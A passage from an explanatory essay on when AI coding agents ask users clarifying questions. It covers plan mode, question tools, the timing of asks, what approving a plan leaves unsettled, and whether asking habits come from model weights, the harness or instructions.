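VOI(0) is the value of the answer at the start, and C(t) is the share of actions so far that depended on the missing detail. If an answer was worth 40 points at the start and half the actions so far depended on that detail, the answer can now be worth at most 20 points. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. That is roughly true of a sent email but not of an edit to a file, so it makes sense that late answers kept more of their value in software repair.

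On this account, another advantage of plan mode is that an agent can read files before asking questions without losing much of the answers' value, because reading leaves nothing to undo. Questions written before any investigation would often miss what the agent needs to know, since Claude Opus 4.6 found far fewer of the blockers in *HIL-BENCH* when it couldn't inspect the database.

The experiment also resembles Codex's asynchronous questions, because the agent kept working until the information arrived. In software repair, learning the goal halfway through instead of near the start lowered success from 86% to 67%. An agent that knows an answer is coming could do better by starting with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If there is no such work, it should probably wait.

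In a separate test on office tasks, agents could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that no model asks at the best time, but that conclusion relies mainly on the results from tool use. On the office tasks, agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, and the timing of information about the goal made no reliable difference. The test also can't show how plan mode would change when agents ask, because they had no separate planning stage.

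### What approving a plan leaves unsettled

A user can approve a plan without resolving an ambiguity in it. Suppose the user in the export example has filtered the reports to show only this year's sales. Claude writes "export the report data as CSV" in its plan, the user takes this to mean the data on the screen, and Claude builds a button that exports every year. Claude asked a question and the user approved the plan, but they never discussed whether the export should follow the filter. Claude could have exposed its assumption by writing "the file will include all years, whatever filter the user has set" in the plan.

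People seem to read plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented but only 3% of permission prompts. Users may have rejected a plan because they caught a wrong assumption, but they may also have changed their mind or wanted more detail. And they can't object to an assumption that the plan leaves out. These rates therefore show that plan approval is a more serious check than a permission prompt, but not how many approved plans were still wrong.

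Answering questions can also make people less careful about what follows, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. A plan that arrives after several questions may look more tailored to the user than it is. Agents tend to stop asking too soon, as in the client interviews in Li and colleagues' *SWE-Clar*. An approved plan based on such an interview would contain many guesses.

Some users who turn off permission prompts still want the agent to ask clarifying questions. Ronacher (2025), a software developer, gave Claude Code full permissions and avoided plan mode because it kept asking for approval. Instead, he had the agent ask him clarifying questions while they wrote a planning document together.

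### Weights, harness or instructions

Much of the change clearly comes from outside the models' weights. The same Codex model could use the question tool in plan mode but not in default mode, and the same Claude model gets different encouragement to ask in each mode. Spring (2026) copied Claude Code's question tool into a toolkit that works with models from OpenAI, Google and others, so the mechanism doesn't depend on one model's training.

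The weights probably still affect how readily an agent uses the tool. In the Cursor forum thread *Wish Cursor would ask more questions back*, one user informally advised another to try other models, saying that some, such as Claude Opus, ask more by default, but gave no measurements. In another thread, *Plan Mode no longer displays the Question dialog*, a user found that Composer 2.5 asked questions through Cursor's dialog, while Grok 4.5 listed them all in one reply and stopped. Both models asked questions, so the difference was in whether they used the dialog.

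Developers have said little about training models to use these tools. Anthropic has described the prompts and interface choices it tried when designing its tool, and wrote that Claude "seemed to like calling this tool", but didn't mention training in that account. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.3-Codex to use a particular format for editing code and to follow project instruction files, but doesn't appear to have said the same about a question tool. Either company could have included one in training without announcing it. Anthropic does say it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, which could make the tool more effective.

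There also appear to be no published ask rates from before and after any of these tools arrived. Anthropic's figures on why Claude Code stops date from February 2026, four months after it got its question tool and six months before auto mode became the default. A before-and-after comparison would have to include every mode, because a large rise in plan mode may barely affect the overall rate. Suppose an agent asks on 10% of vague tasks, and plan mode raises this to 60% but handles only a fifth of those tasks. The overall rate rises to 20%. If a new default then halves the rate on the remaining tasks to 5%, the overall rate falls to 16%, even though the question tool is as effective as before.

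For now, ask-user tools and plan approval seem to work around the pattern rather than reverse it. Plan mode brings questions forward to when answers are most useful, and users who choose it probably get more questions. Outside plan mode, Anthropic's and OpenAI's defaults and prompts have mostly favoured carrying on without asking, though Codex's asynchronous questions may change that. Developers could test the effects of the question tool and the instruction to keep working by randomly varying both among users of the same model, then counting the model's questions and users' later corrections.
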